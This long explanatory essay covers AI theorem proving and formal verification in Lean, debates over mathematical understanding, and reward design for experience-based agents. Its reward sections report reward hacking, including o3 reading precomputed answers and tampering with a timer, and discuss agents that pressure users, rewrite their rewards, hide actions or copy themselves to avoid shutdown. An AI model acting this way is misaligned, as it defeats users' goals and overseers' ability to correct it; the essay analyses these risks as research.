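In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, and only an attempt to prove it would fail.

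A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose the author excluded 0 but wrote n = 3 instead of n ≥ 3. The code would state only the case that Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century. Lean would accept a proof of that case, and its output would not show that the rest of the theorem was missing.

Such errors are common. The miniF2F test, which researchers often use to compare AI provers, pairs competition problems in ordinary language with formal versions. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found that the two versions disagreed for more than half of the problems. When they tested the whole process of reading a problem, translating it into formal language and proving it, the best accuracy was about 36%. It rose to 70% after they corrected the test.

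A statement is easier to check when the library already contains more of the concepts it uses. Mathlib lacks some of the concepts needed for the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, so one attempt to state it relies on over 10,000 extra lines of code. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions.

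Buzzard writes on Xena that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for a complete list, because a wrong definition would probably leave a group off the list and make the theorem false. But a proof would not catch every error. If the definition of "simple" were too narrow, for example, the list would be easier to complete. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that formalising mathematics badly and in haste could do lasting damage. Poor definitions are a good reason to worry about this, since later theorems would rely on them.

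When a human problem is translated into a formal statement, AI systems can help compare the two versions, but the formal one must match what mathematicians meant. If a system invents a conjecture directly in Lean, there is no earlier wording to match, so faithful translation becomes an issue only when the system or someone else explains the conjecture to people.

### The proofs of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results that an internal model had found. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. Finding the solutions would have cost customers roughly $2,000 in total.

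OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. It later withdrew three over a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, as one would expect if Lean's checker catches this kind of mistake. But Lean code alone did not show that a paper's main claim was right. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did.

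The headline result of one of these papers is a proof, in full generality, of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls "already an impressive achievement". The code proves only this corollary, but a reader who saw only that "the proof is checked in Lean" would think it proved the full conjecture.

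The Riemann hypothesis was a clearer case. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(s), whose input s can be a complex number, meaning one with a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that at every other zero the real part of s is 1/2, which would put a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean code, made with the company's model Claude.

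The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it after several checks:

- **The statement.** Mathlib already contained a short statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Volunteers put it in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.
- **The code.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
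- **The proof.** Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several independent checkers in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, if set theory is consistent.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also examined the axioms, the assumptions a proof may use without justification. An author could cheat by adding the desired conclusion as an axiom. Alpöge's main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker finished checking the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

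People had to understand the short statement and the definitions behind it, but not the 17 million lines. A proof's validity no longer depends on a human reader, though people still write the checkers, choose the axioms and decide how many independent checks are enough. Large proofs also require powerful computers. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

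The search for the proof also involved people. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, quotes a journalist contrasting these months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt, but Lean applies the same standard to both.

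### Solving problems and understanding them

Alpöge did not publish a readable paper. The attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians therefore knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they understood why.

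Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had warned about this two months earlier in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They issued the declaration, which Tao signed and posted, on 11 September, about a week after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. They accept that AI can solve major problems but object to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark.

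The medallists argue that famous problems used to be a good measure of progress because solving one was a sure sign of new insights. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution, until students could learn it from a textbook. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. If companies produce solutions quickly, without isolating the new ideas or crediting earlier ones, more solved problems need not mean more understanding. The medallists also fear for students, who develop by working on problems, and for the exchange of ideas between mathematicians.

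On this argument, solving a century-old problem was a reliable sign that people had learned something new only while they had to find the proof themselves. A machine can now solve such a problem without anyone learning much. Terence Tao, one of the medallists, had made a similar point in August. In remarks that appear in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he said that mathematicians had relied on outcomes alone until people found a way to "automate outcomes without process".

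Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems mainly in order to understand to those who seek understanding mainly in order to solve problems. Gowers belongs to a large group whose temperament the declaration seems to treat as wrong. For those who mainly want the answer, solving the Riemann hypothesis is a goal in itself rather than a proxy for something else.

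*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who argues that standards of understanding have always changed and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups was already more than any one person could absorb. Nguyen also calls understanding partly a luxury, because a true theorem can be useful even if nobody knows why it is true.

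M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the aim but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded the number of papers. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, similarly complains that mathematicians have not nurtured students and ideas with the care the declaration describes. These criticisms show that the profession has often failed to follow its stated aim, but not that the aim is wrong. Nguyen's argument is more damaging to the declaration because it gives a reason to value proofs that nobody understands.

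### Whether understanding has to be human

Doğan also asks why anyone should expect AI to become extremely good at proving theorems yet still lack understanding. The answer depends on what understanding is supposed to do.

If understanding a proof means being able to use its ideas elsewhere, a machine could understand one, and researchers could test whether it does. They could give one of two copies of the same AI prover the main ideas of a hypothetical proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then have both copies try to prove related theorems with the same amount of computing power. If the copy with the ideas proved many more theorems, including some that didn't follow immediately, it would have gained more from those ideas than the knowledge that the hypothesis is true. Lean could check the results, so no person would need to follow the proofs.

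Many mathematicians instead want mathematics to advance human understanding. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems the residue of mathematical work and follows William Thurston, who asked how mathematicians advance human understanding. On this view, a machine's understanding can't substitute for a person's, just as hiring an interpreter doesn't teach anyone Spanish. Because the goal is human understanding, no improvement in machines could remove humans from it. But this is a view about what mathematics is for, and someone who wants a reliable method of encryption can reasonably hold another.

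AI might also help people understand difficult proofs by rewriting them more clearly, and there are early signs that this could work. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes a reader who found most of OpenAI's papers hard even for experts. The same reader reports that a colleague asked Claude for a better version of one paper and got it. Lean guarantees the theorem in such a case, but the explanation could still be misleading. Researchers could test an explanation by checking whether people can solve new problems after reading it, much as Schut and colleagues tested grandmasters on new chess puzzles.

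### Programs that look for interesting mathematics

Machines can already prove far more theorems than anyone wants to read. For example, 4,817 + 295 = 5,112 is a theorem, and there are infinitely many like it. For decades, researchers have tried to build programs that identify which theorems are worth proving.

One early program, Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, began making conjectures about graphs (networks of points and lines) in the 1980s. A typical conjecture was that one numerical property of a graph is never larger than another. Graffiti later kept the list short by accepting a new conjecture only if it held for every graph in the program's memory and gave a tighter limit than all the earlier conjectures for at least one of them. For example, if the true value for some graph was 5 and the earlier conjectures implied only that it was at most 8, a new one that implied it was at most 6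 could stay. Mathematicians then chose which conjectures to work on and published proofs of several.

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system that did without most human material. It started from the axioms of logic, arithmetic or group theory and a network with random parameters. It wrote conjectures and tried to prove them, aiming for ones that were hard but that it could still prove. It rated a conjecture as harder when the network had assigned a lower probability to the steps of the proof it found. The conjectures became harder as training went on, and Minimo also got better at proving theorems that people had written for a textbook and a tutorial game.

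Difficulty is a poor substitute for interest, however, as Bailey and colleagues found when their model filled its practice theorems with "or".

Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) tried to learn a measure of how interesting a mathematical idea is instead of choosing one. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* describes an environment called FERMAT, in which a program can define new concepts, make conjectures and try to prove them. The program uses a scoring formula to choose which ideas to develop next. A language model writes many such formulas as short programs, and the ones that lead to the best discoveries become the starting point for the next round. In elementary number theory and finite fields, the resulting formulas did better than older, hand-written ones.

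The researchers scored a formula by how many concepts from a list of known human mathematics it helped the program rediscover. A formula that led the program from basic arithmetic to prime numbers would get credit, but one that led to an equally useful concept nobody had thought of would not. The program learned its own measure of interest, but people supplied the standard for judging it. Such a list is a reasonable test of whether the method works at all, but it cannot show that a system has gone beyond human mathematics.

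Another approach is to measure how useful a theorem is in proving others. If a theorem takes 50 steps to prove and saves 10 steps in each of 20 other proofs, it saves 150 steps overall. In *REFACTOR*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a network to find reusable theorems inside longer proofs. It extracted 16 new theorems from Metamath, another library of formal mathematics. After they rewrote the library's proofs to use these theorems, each one appeared 733.5 times on average, and the proofs became shorter. An AI prover trained on the rewritten library also proved more test theorems.

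| System | How it chose ideas | What the researchers used to judge the results |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti | Tighter limits than earlier conjectures | Mathematicians' interest and proofs |
| Minimo | Hard for itself, but provable | Its own rising difficulty, and human-written theorems |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues' formulas | Scores from programs that a language model wrote | The number of known human concepts rediscovered |
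| REFACTOR | Patterns learned from how people divide up proofs | Frequency of use, proof length and success on test theorems |

Language models can also directly rate how interesting a mathematics problem is. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings with those of online participants and Olympiad competitors. Many models broadly agreed with people about which problems were interesting, but most did not reproduce the spread of people's ratings, and their reasons matched people's only weakly. Because the comparison used human opinion as the standard, a model with better taste than the participants would have scored worse for disagreeing with them.

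REFACTOR's measures come closest to measuring how interesting a theorem is without asking people. A program can count how often a theorem is useful, and that count, such as 733, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the theorem. A reader commenting on the blog post *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* suggests a related sign, that worthwhile research connects to other areas of mathematics. A program could measure this too, by counting how many distant parts of a library use a result.

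Both measures depend on what is in the library. Metamath contains the mathematics that people chose to formalise, so a theorem scores well there if it helps with human mathematics. A system could instead build its own library, but it could then raise the score by adding thousands of nearly identical theorems that all use the same result. Its designers would need a rule for which theorems count, such as ignoring any that follow from another in a few steps. Programs could apply that rule without human help. Two systems with different rules could both produce valid mathematics but rate the value of the same theorems differently.

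## Rewards measured in the world

Lean can check a proof because mathematicians have written down exactly what counts as one. Nobody has defined being fit, speaking good Spanish or running a company well as exactly. When developers train a language model on tasks like these, they usually have people rate its answers. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton propose that agents should instead get their reward from what happens after they act.

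### The limits of human ratings

Suppose an AI assistant suggests a cake recipe. An expert could read the recipe and grade it, or someone could bake the cake and report whether it tasted good. Silver and Sutton call the expert's grade human prejudgement, because it comes before anyone has seen the consequences. The report from whoever ate the cake is a grounded reward, one computed from measured consequences. A grounded reward can therefore come from people, if they report what happened to them. Silver and Sutton give the example of a dog, which learns entirely from experience even though people are part of that experience.

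They argue that prejudgement usually limits an agent's performance. An agent trained on experts' marks learns to write recipes that look good to experts. If an odd combination of ingredients would taste better but looks like a mistake, the experts mark it down and the agent learns to avoid it. More marks from the same experts would not help. Human raters might similarly have trained AlphaGo not to play its famous move against Lee Sedol. An agent trained on ratings may still outperform its raters, because the limit is what they can appreciate, which may be well above what they can do themselves. Many readers, for example, can recognise a better novel than they could write.

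Silver and Sutton make the same argument about ways of thinking. An agent trained on the human reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event as the work of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each by making predictions, running experiments and changing their minds. An agent that only imitates people would repeat whatever errors were common when its training data was written.

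Many quantities measured in the world can serve as rewards, including costs, error rates, exam results, energy use and profit. An agent working on global warming could get its reward from measurements of carbon dioxide. One looking for stronger materials could get its reward from a simulator that calculates how much force a material withstands, although that reward would be only as good as the assumptions people built into the simulator. Such signals fit Sutton's verification principle because the agent can check its results without asking an expert.

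### How the user's goal stays at the top

Silver and Sutton think a single reward signal might be enough to produce a very capable agent, because achieving even a simple goal in a complicated world takes many skills. But an agent that only maximised profit would be of little use to someone who wanted to learn Spanish. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a two-level scheme.

At the lower level, the agent learns to increase a reward computed from measured signals. A neural network computes this reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks for help getting fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. For help with Spanish, it might use exam results. At the upper level, the user says how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network so that it chooses or combines the signals differently. The agent can learn from constant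 measurements while the user gives only occasional feedback.

In this scheme, experts no longer need to supply examples or grade the agent's actions, and nobody needs to compare the agent with a person. But the user still supplies the goal and has the final say on whether the agent is achieving it. Silver and Sutton describe user feedback as the "top-level goal", so their proposal keeps human-chosen criteria.

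Sutton told Patel that the reward function "is arbitrary." Nothing in reinforcement learning determines which number the agent should increase, and this is one reason the scheme needs a goal from outside.

### A fitness plan under two sets of weights

The fitness example shows how much this choice matters. Silver and Sutton give no formula for it, so the formula and all the numbers here are invented. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of three changes after two months:

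R = w₁ × H + w₂ × S + w₃ × T

H is the fall in resting heart rate in beats per minute, S is the extra sleep per night in units of ten minutes, and T is the extra steps per day in thousands. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each change counts. The agent is comparing two plans:

| | Plan A: hard runs before work | Plan B: evening walks and an earlier bedtime |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in resting heart rate | 8 beats per minute | 3 beats per minute |
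| Change in sleep per night | 20 minutes less | 40 minutes more |
| Extra steps per day | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Reward with weights 3, 1, 1 | 24 − 2 + 4 = 26 | 9 + 4 + 2 = 15 |
| Reward with weights 1, 3, 1 | 8 − 6 + 4 = 6 | 3 + 12 + 2 = 17 |

Plan A is better if heart rate counts most, and plan B is better if sleep does. The measurements are the same in both cases, so more accurate heart monitors or sleep trackers would not settle which plan to choose.

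Giving every signal the same weight does not avoid the choice either. With all three weights set to 1, plan A wins by 10 to 9. But if the programmer counts sleep in units of five minutes instead of ten, plan B wins by 13 to 8.

One could derive the weights from further measurements, such as how much each change adds to a person's expected lifespan, but only if someone had decided that a long life was the goal. A user who wants to feel less tired this month could reasonably use different weights. A program could search for the weights, but it would need a score for comparing them. The weights stop mattering only when one plan is at least as good on all three signals and better on at least one. Even then, someone has chosen the signals and decided, for example, that more sleep is an improvement.

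In the two-level scheme, the user's feedback is supposed to adjust the weights, so the user never has to name a weight or even know that there are any. Say the agent starts with weights of 3, 1 and 1 and recommends plan A, and the user complains of being exhausted. The network then raises the weight on sleep. Once that weight passes about 2.8, plan B gets the higher reward and the agent recommends it instead.

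In *Experience Is More Than Reward*, Deniz (2026) agrees that agents should learn from real outcomes but finds this part of the proposal incomplete. Deniz asks which observations should become rewards, how their meaning should change with context, and which signal should take priority when two conflict. Silver and Sutton answer only generally, saying that the reward function will adapt. User feedback could settle some conflicts, as it does in the example, but a user might be unhappy in the first week of an exercise plan and grateful a year later, and Silver and Sutton do not explain how the network should weigh these conflicting reports.

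Deniz also points out that a reward discards information. Plan A's score of 26 does not show that the user is losing sleep. A failed software test shows that something is wrong, but an error message may show where, and a colleague can explain why. Deniz wants agents to learn from this kind of information as well as from rewards. Sutton would partly agree, since his agent also learns its model of the world mostly from observation. But a colleague's explanation is a human contribution, so Deniz's agents might depend on people more than Silver and Sutton's would.

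### Correcting a bad reward in time

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects powerful AI to be built much as Silver and Sutton describe but thinks their scheme would make it dangerous. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) begins with specification gaming, another name for reward hacking. An agent rewarded for the steps a wearable tracker records could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, one rewarded for a user's sleep could drug the user, and one rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Making the user's satisfaction part of the reward would not solve this, because the agent could pressure the user into reporting satisfaction.

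Another problem, goal misgeneralisation, can arise even if the reward is right. An agent usually uses its value function to compare plans, and the function's predictions may be wrong for a kind of plan the agent has never tried. Byrnes gives the example of an addictive drug, which would activate the brain's reward system but which many people refuse to try because they have learned to value other things. Some people with alcoholism take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect changes their own reward function. This is sensible for the person, but the same behaviour in an AI agent would mean that it was pursuing something other than what its programmer chose to reward, and that it might rewrite the reward function to match its own goals.

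Programmers currently deal with both problems by watching what the agent does, switching it off, changing the reward and training it again. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, for example, an agent collected points by spinning in circles, and rewarding it for passing places along the course might fix that. Byrnes expects this approach to keep working for some time. It would fail once an agent could plan around being switched off. Such an agent could behave well until it had copied itself to another computer, when it would be too late to correct its reward.

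Silver and Sutton had already offered a partial answer in their paper. They argue that people set goals for each other and change them when they see someone gaming the system or causing harm, and that the reward function could change in the same way. If an agent set out to make as many paperclips as possible, they say, signs of human concern would alter its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that the time physical experiments take may slow any self-improvement. They accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". On a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that an enormous amount of research was still needed to make this safe.

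Byrnes replies that adjusting the weights does not help if every set of weights is dangerous. An agent could choose among combinations of a hundred signals, but he thinks each combination would give it a reason to take control of whatever produces the signals. He supports this claim with examples, not a proof, and it holds only if the agent is very capable and indifferent to people. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, because something in the human brain's reward system makes most people care about others, but nobody yet knows how that works.

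How well gradual correction works depends on what the agent can do between corrections. A fitness app that can only send messages can give bad advice for a week without doing much harm, and its user can complain. An agent that can spend money, hire people and copy itself might make a first serious mistake that nobody can undo. Silver and Sutton want agents to act on their own for long periods, and acknowledge that this gives people fewer opportunities to intervene. Their answer is therefore least convincing for the most autonomous agents. Deniz adds that an agent able to notice human concern could also learn to hide the actions that make people intervene.

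### What makes a high reward a failure

Anyone who worries about reward hacking already accepts that the reward does not define success, because a result counts as reward hacking only if it fails some other standard. For example, if an agent is rewarded for a user's step count, attaching the step tracker to a paint shaker might record 40,000 steps a day. This would be an excellent result if the reward were the only standard, but it is reward hacking because it does not meet the user's wish to be fitter.

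The other standard is human in this case, but the argument does not show that it has to be. An animal that prefers an artificial sweetener to real food gets a pleasant taste but no energy. If it starves, its sense of taste has failed by the standard of its own survival, though this raises the same dispute as the squirrel example, over whether survival is a standard without an observer.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measured how often models raise their scores in ways the task designers did not intend in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, but in only 0.7% of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. One likely reason is that o3 could see exactly how RE-Bench would score its work. In one attempt, it was supposed to write a fast program whose output would be compared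 with a correct answer. Instead, it found the answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned that, and interfered with the timer. When METR described this kind of behaviour to o3 and asked whether such behaviour followed the user's intentions, the model answered no ten times out of ten. METR could not have identified these attempts as failures from the score alone, because the hacks were designed to raise it.

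In a comment below his 2025 post, Byrnes called o3's dishonesty a minor problem that companies would probably correct very soon. The problem seems to have lasted longer. In November 2026, Mowshowitz warned that GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, not a measurement like METR's.

Developers can sometimes measure how often a reward is wrong and correct for it. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained agents to carry out tasks on a desktop computer, such as changing a setting. Most desktop programs give no signal that a task is complete, so a separate vision-language model looked at the final screenshot and the instruction and awarded 1 for success or 0 for failure. The researchers compared its verdicts with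 correct labels on tasks they had set aside, which gave them two error rates: e₋, the share of failures that it passed, and e₊, the share of successes that it failed. They then replaced each verdict r̃ with a corrected reward:

r̂ = (r̃ − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

Suppose the evaluator passes 10% of failures and fails 20% of successes. The reward is then set to 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29, for a pass and −0.1 / 0.7, or about −0.14, for a fail. A successful attempt gets a pass 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1. The average for a failed attempt is 0. Individual verdicts can still be wrong, but the average reward is the same as it would be if every verdict were correct.

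The best agents trained this way completed 20.3% of tasks on a Mac benchmark, up from 8.4% before training, and improved from 33.1% to 44.2% on Windows and from 28.3% to 43.2% on Linux. On average, agents trained with the corrected reward scored 5.1 percentage points higher than those trained with the uncorrected one. The method needs correct labels only to measure the evaluator's errors and to test the finished agent. It assumes that the evaluator's error rates stay roughly constant during training. If an agent learned to produce misleading screenshots, the evaluator would pass more failures, and someone would have to measure the error rates again.

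### Learning from users' corrections

Often there is no correct label to compare an output with. When a programming assistant suggests the next few lines of code, several suggestions might run without errors, but the programmer may want only one of them. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the lack of an "automatic oracle" and uses the programmer as the oracle instead.

Their system, Echo, records the code before and after the cursor when the assistant makes a suggestion. The programmer may accept the suggestion, change it or type something else. Echo waits until the programmer has finished with that part of the file, then treats the code now there as the correct answer. Another language model cuts this down to what the assistant should have suggested, and filters remove unclear or unsafe examples. The assistant then trains to produce the programmer's version.

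Dong and colleagues tested Echo on a code-completion tool that more than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud used daily. Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of all code that came from the tool rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Acceptance among users outside the company also rose, from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the tool had not just learned the habits of Tencent's programmers.

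Echo uses what happened after the assistant acted, and Dong and colleagues present this as learning from experience. But the assistant learns by imitating code that people chose to keep, so Echo is a way of collecting human examples during normal work. It may therefore have a ceiling similar to the one Silver and Sutton describe. If a programmer deletes a better solution because it looks unfamiliar, Echo will train the assistant not to suggest it again. Dong and colleagues recognise that the final code may be a temporary "compromise" and not the best solution, and suggest building an automatic system to judge its quality. They also note that creative work may have no single correct answer, so the user's satisfaction would have to be the standard.

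Acceptance by the person doing the work is still a useful measure for someone deciding whether to buy such a tool. The research organisation Epoch AI applied a stricter version of this measure to whole tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the organisation gave six models tasks from its own work and that none met its "employee standard". Comparison with human employees is useful here because an employer wants to know whether a model can do work that it now pays people to do.

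### Experts' choices between research proposals

Work whose results may take years to appear is even harder to judge. AI companies want models to help with safety research, which often concerns the risks of systems that do not exist yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two safety research proposals is better. They had no outcomes to compare against, so they used experienced researchers' opinions as the correct answers.

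Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers per question. They scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussions, counting only preferences the researcher felt strongly confident about.

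For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the confident researcher 60% of the time, and the worst did so 41% of the time. Almost all the models' results could have come from guessing. Fable 5 scored 48% when it used little reasoning, so thinking for longer seems to have helped.

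In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (2026) tested newer models in November. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. With 92 pairs, luck typically moves a score by about five percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. But the newer models had clearly not improved on this test as much as they had in mathematics and programming.

The models made some of the errors because they misunderstood the task. The researchers had told them not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, but they often did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on 18 pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points. A reader on the forum LessWrong also objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 had written little reasoning and had not searched the web. More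 time might change the experts' answers as well as the models'.

TASTE's labels are human prejudgement in Silver and Sutton's sense, because nobody carried out the proposals before judging them. A model could fail the test because its judgment is worse than the experts' or because it is better. TASTE keeps only clear preferences, which makes the labels more reliable but excludes the cases that divide experts, where better judgment would be most useful.

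Other tests replace some expert opinion with later events. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives models the research literature up to 2025 and scores their proposals by how closely they match papers published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models often chose the same tasks as human researchers but rarely the same concrete approach. Even an excellent proposal would score badly on such a test if no one else had thought of it. The researchers therefore also asked experts to compare proposals with published papers in a blind review, and the most unusual AI proposals did worst. This result makes it less likely that the models were seeing opportunities that people had missed, but it again uses expert opinion as the standard.

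*TastyBench* uses the rate at which a paper gains citations as a sign of how much it helped other researchers. *Proof of Time* asks models to predict citations, awards and other events after a cut-off date. These outcomes are measurable, but they reflect what human researchers found useful or impressive, and a paper in a crowded field can collect more citations than a better one in a small field. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) compared models' preferences with authors' stated plans in 80 pairs of research directions and reported where the two differed, without treating any choice as correct. Their results describe a model's taste but don't show whether it is good.

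*rTaste* (2026) comes closest to a grounded reward. Agents read a recent paper, propose experiments and predict the results, and the researchers then compare the predictions with what the experiments find. The agents' predictions were better than predictions based only on how often each outcome occurs. But when an agent chose the best of its own proposals, the researchers found no evidence that its choice was better than the proposal it had written first. Comparing predictions with results also can't settle whether a question was worth asking.

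### Forecasting contests

In a forecasting contest, neither the organisers nor other experts need an opinion about how good a forecast is. The participants give probabilities for future events, and the events decide the scores. One common measure, the Brier score, is

B = (p − x)²

where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. On average, forecasters do best under this rule by giving the probability they actually believe, so they gain nothing by sounding more certain than they are.

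AI systems now do very well in these contests. According to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), they took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. Metaculus, the forecasting site that runs the cup, also compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead had shrunk from 20 points per question in spring 2025 to 0.26, a statistical tie.

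The professionals are a human reference, and the contest could rank the bots without them. It is harder to remove the people who choose the questions, word them precisely enough to have an answer, and check afterwards what happened. The choice of questions can determine who wins. Suppose, with invented scores where higher is better, that a bot averages 30 points on economic questions and 10 on political ones, while a team of people averages 20 and 25. In a contest with 80 economic and 20 political questions, the bot wins by 26 to 21. If the numbers of questions are reversed, the people win by 24 to 14. Both contests score answers against events rather than opinions, but the events do not determine how many questions of each kind to include.

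A program could write the questions too, for example by asking every week whether each of a thousand rivers will be higher or lower in seven days. River gauges could settle the answers automatically. The contest would very accurately measure skill at predicting river levels, but a forecaster who understood only elections would do badly.

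## Curious and playful agents that are given no task

A forecasting contest needs someone to choose the questions, but some researchers have given agents no question, task or score, to see what they learn when left alone. Many of these agents use intrinsic motivation, a reward computed from the agent's own learning or surprise rather than from success at an assigned task. Since nobody tells such an agent what to achieve, it is not obvious how to judge whether it has done well.

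### Curiosity as a reward for surprise

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments. After each action the agent predicts what it will observe next, and it gets more reward the more wrong it was:

r_t = −log p(φ(x_{t+1}) | x_t, a_t)

Here x_t is what the agent observes at time t, a_t is its action, and φ is a network that condenses an observation into a shorter list of numbers. p is the probability that the agent's model assigned to what happened. Suppose an agent opens a door for the first time and its model had assigned the room behind it a probability of 1%. The reward is −log 0.01, or about 4.6. After many visits the model assigns the same room 90%, the reward falls to about 0.1, and the agent can get more reward by looking elsewhere. In practice, the reward was the squared distance between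 the predicted and actual numbers, which also grows with surprise.

Burda and colleagues trained curious agents in 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated physics tasks, a two-player version of Pong and two 3D mazes, without showing them the game scores. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the goal. In Breakout, for example, an agent that earns a point for each moment it survives will get a high score. The curious agents learned to avoid dying anyway, since death sent them back to the start, which they could already predict.

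With the better of the two main versions of φ, the agents scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. Another agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros., found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In two-player Pong, curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles, and the rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the software running the game.

The researchers still used game scores to judge most of these results. They acknowledged that points are only a proxy for exploration, because a game's scoring "might not align at all" with what a curious agent does. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the agents did worse than random play. They may have explored badly, or explored well in games that give no points for it, and there is no way to tell which from the scores. In two-player Pong the score was meaningless because the same agent played both sides,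 so the researchers measured how long the games lasted, which was another standard they chose themselves.

The people who designed the environments also influenced the results. Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents tend to score points because game designers are good at leading a player from one new thing to the next. In Mario, for example, a player who keeps moving right sees new things and also gets closer to winning. Curiosity may therefore work less well in a world that nobody designed to be explored.

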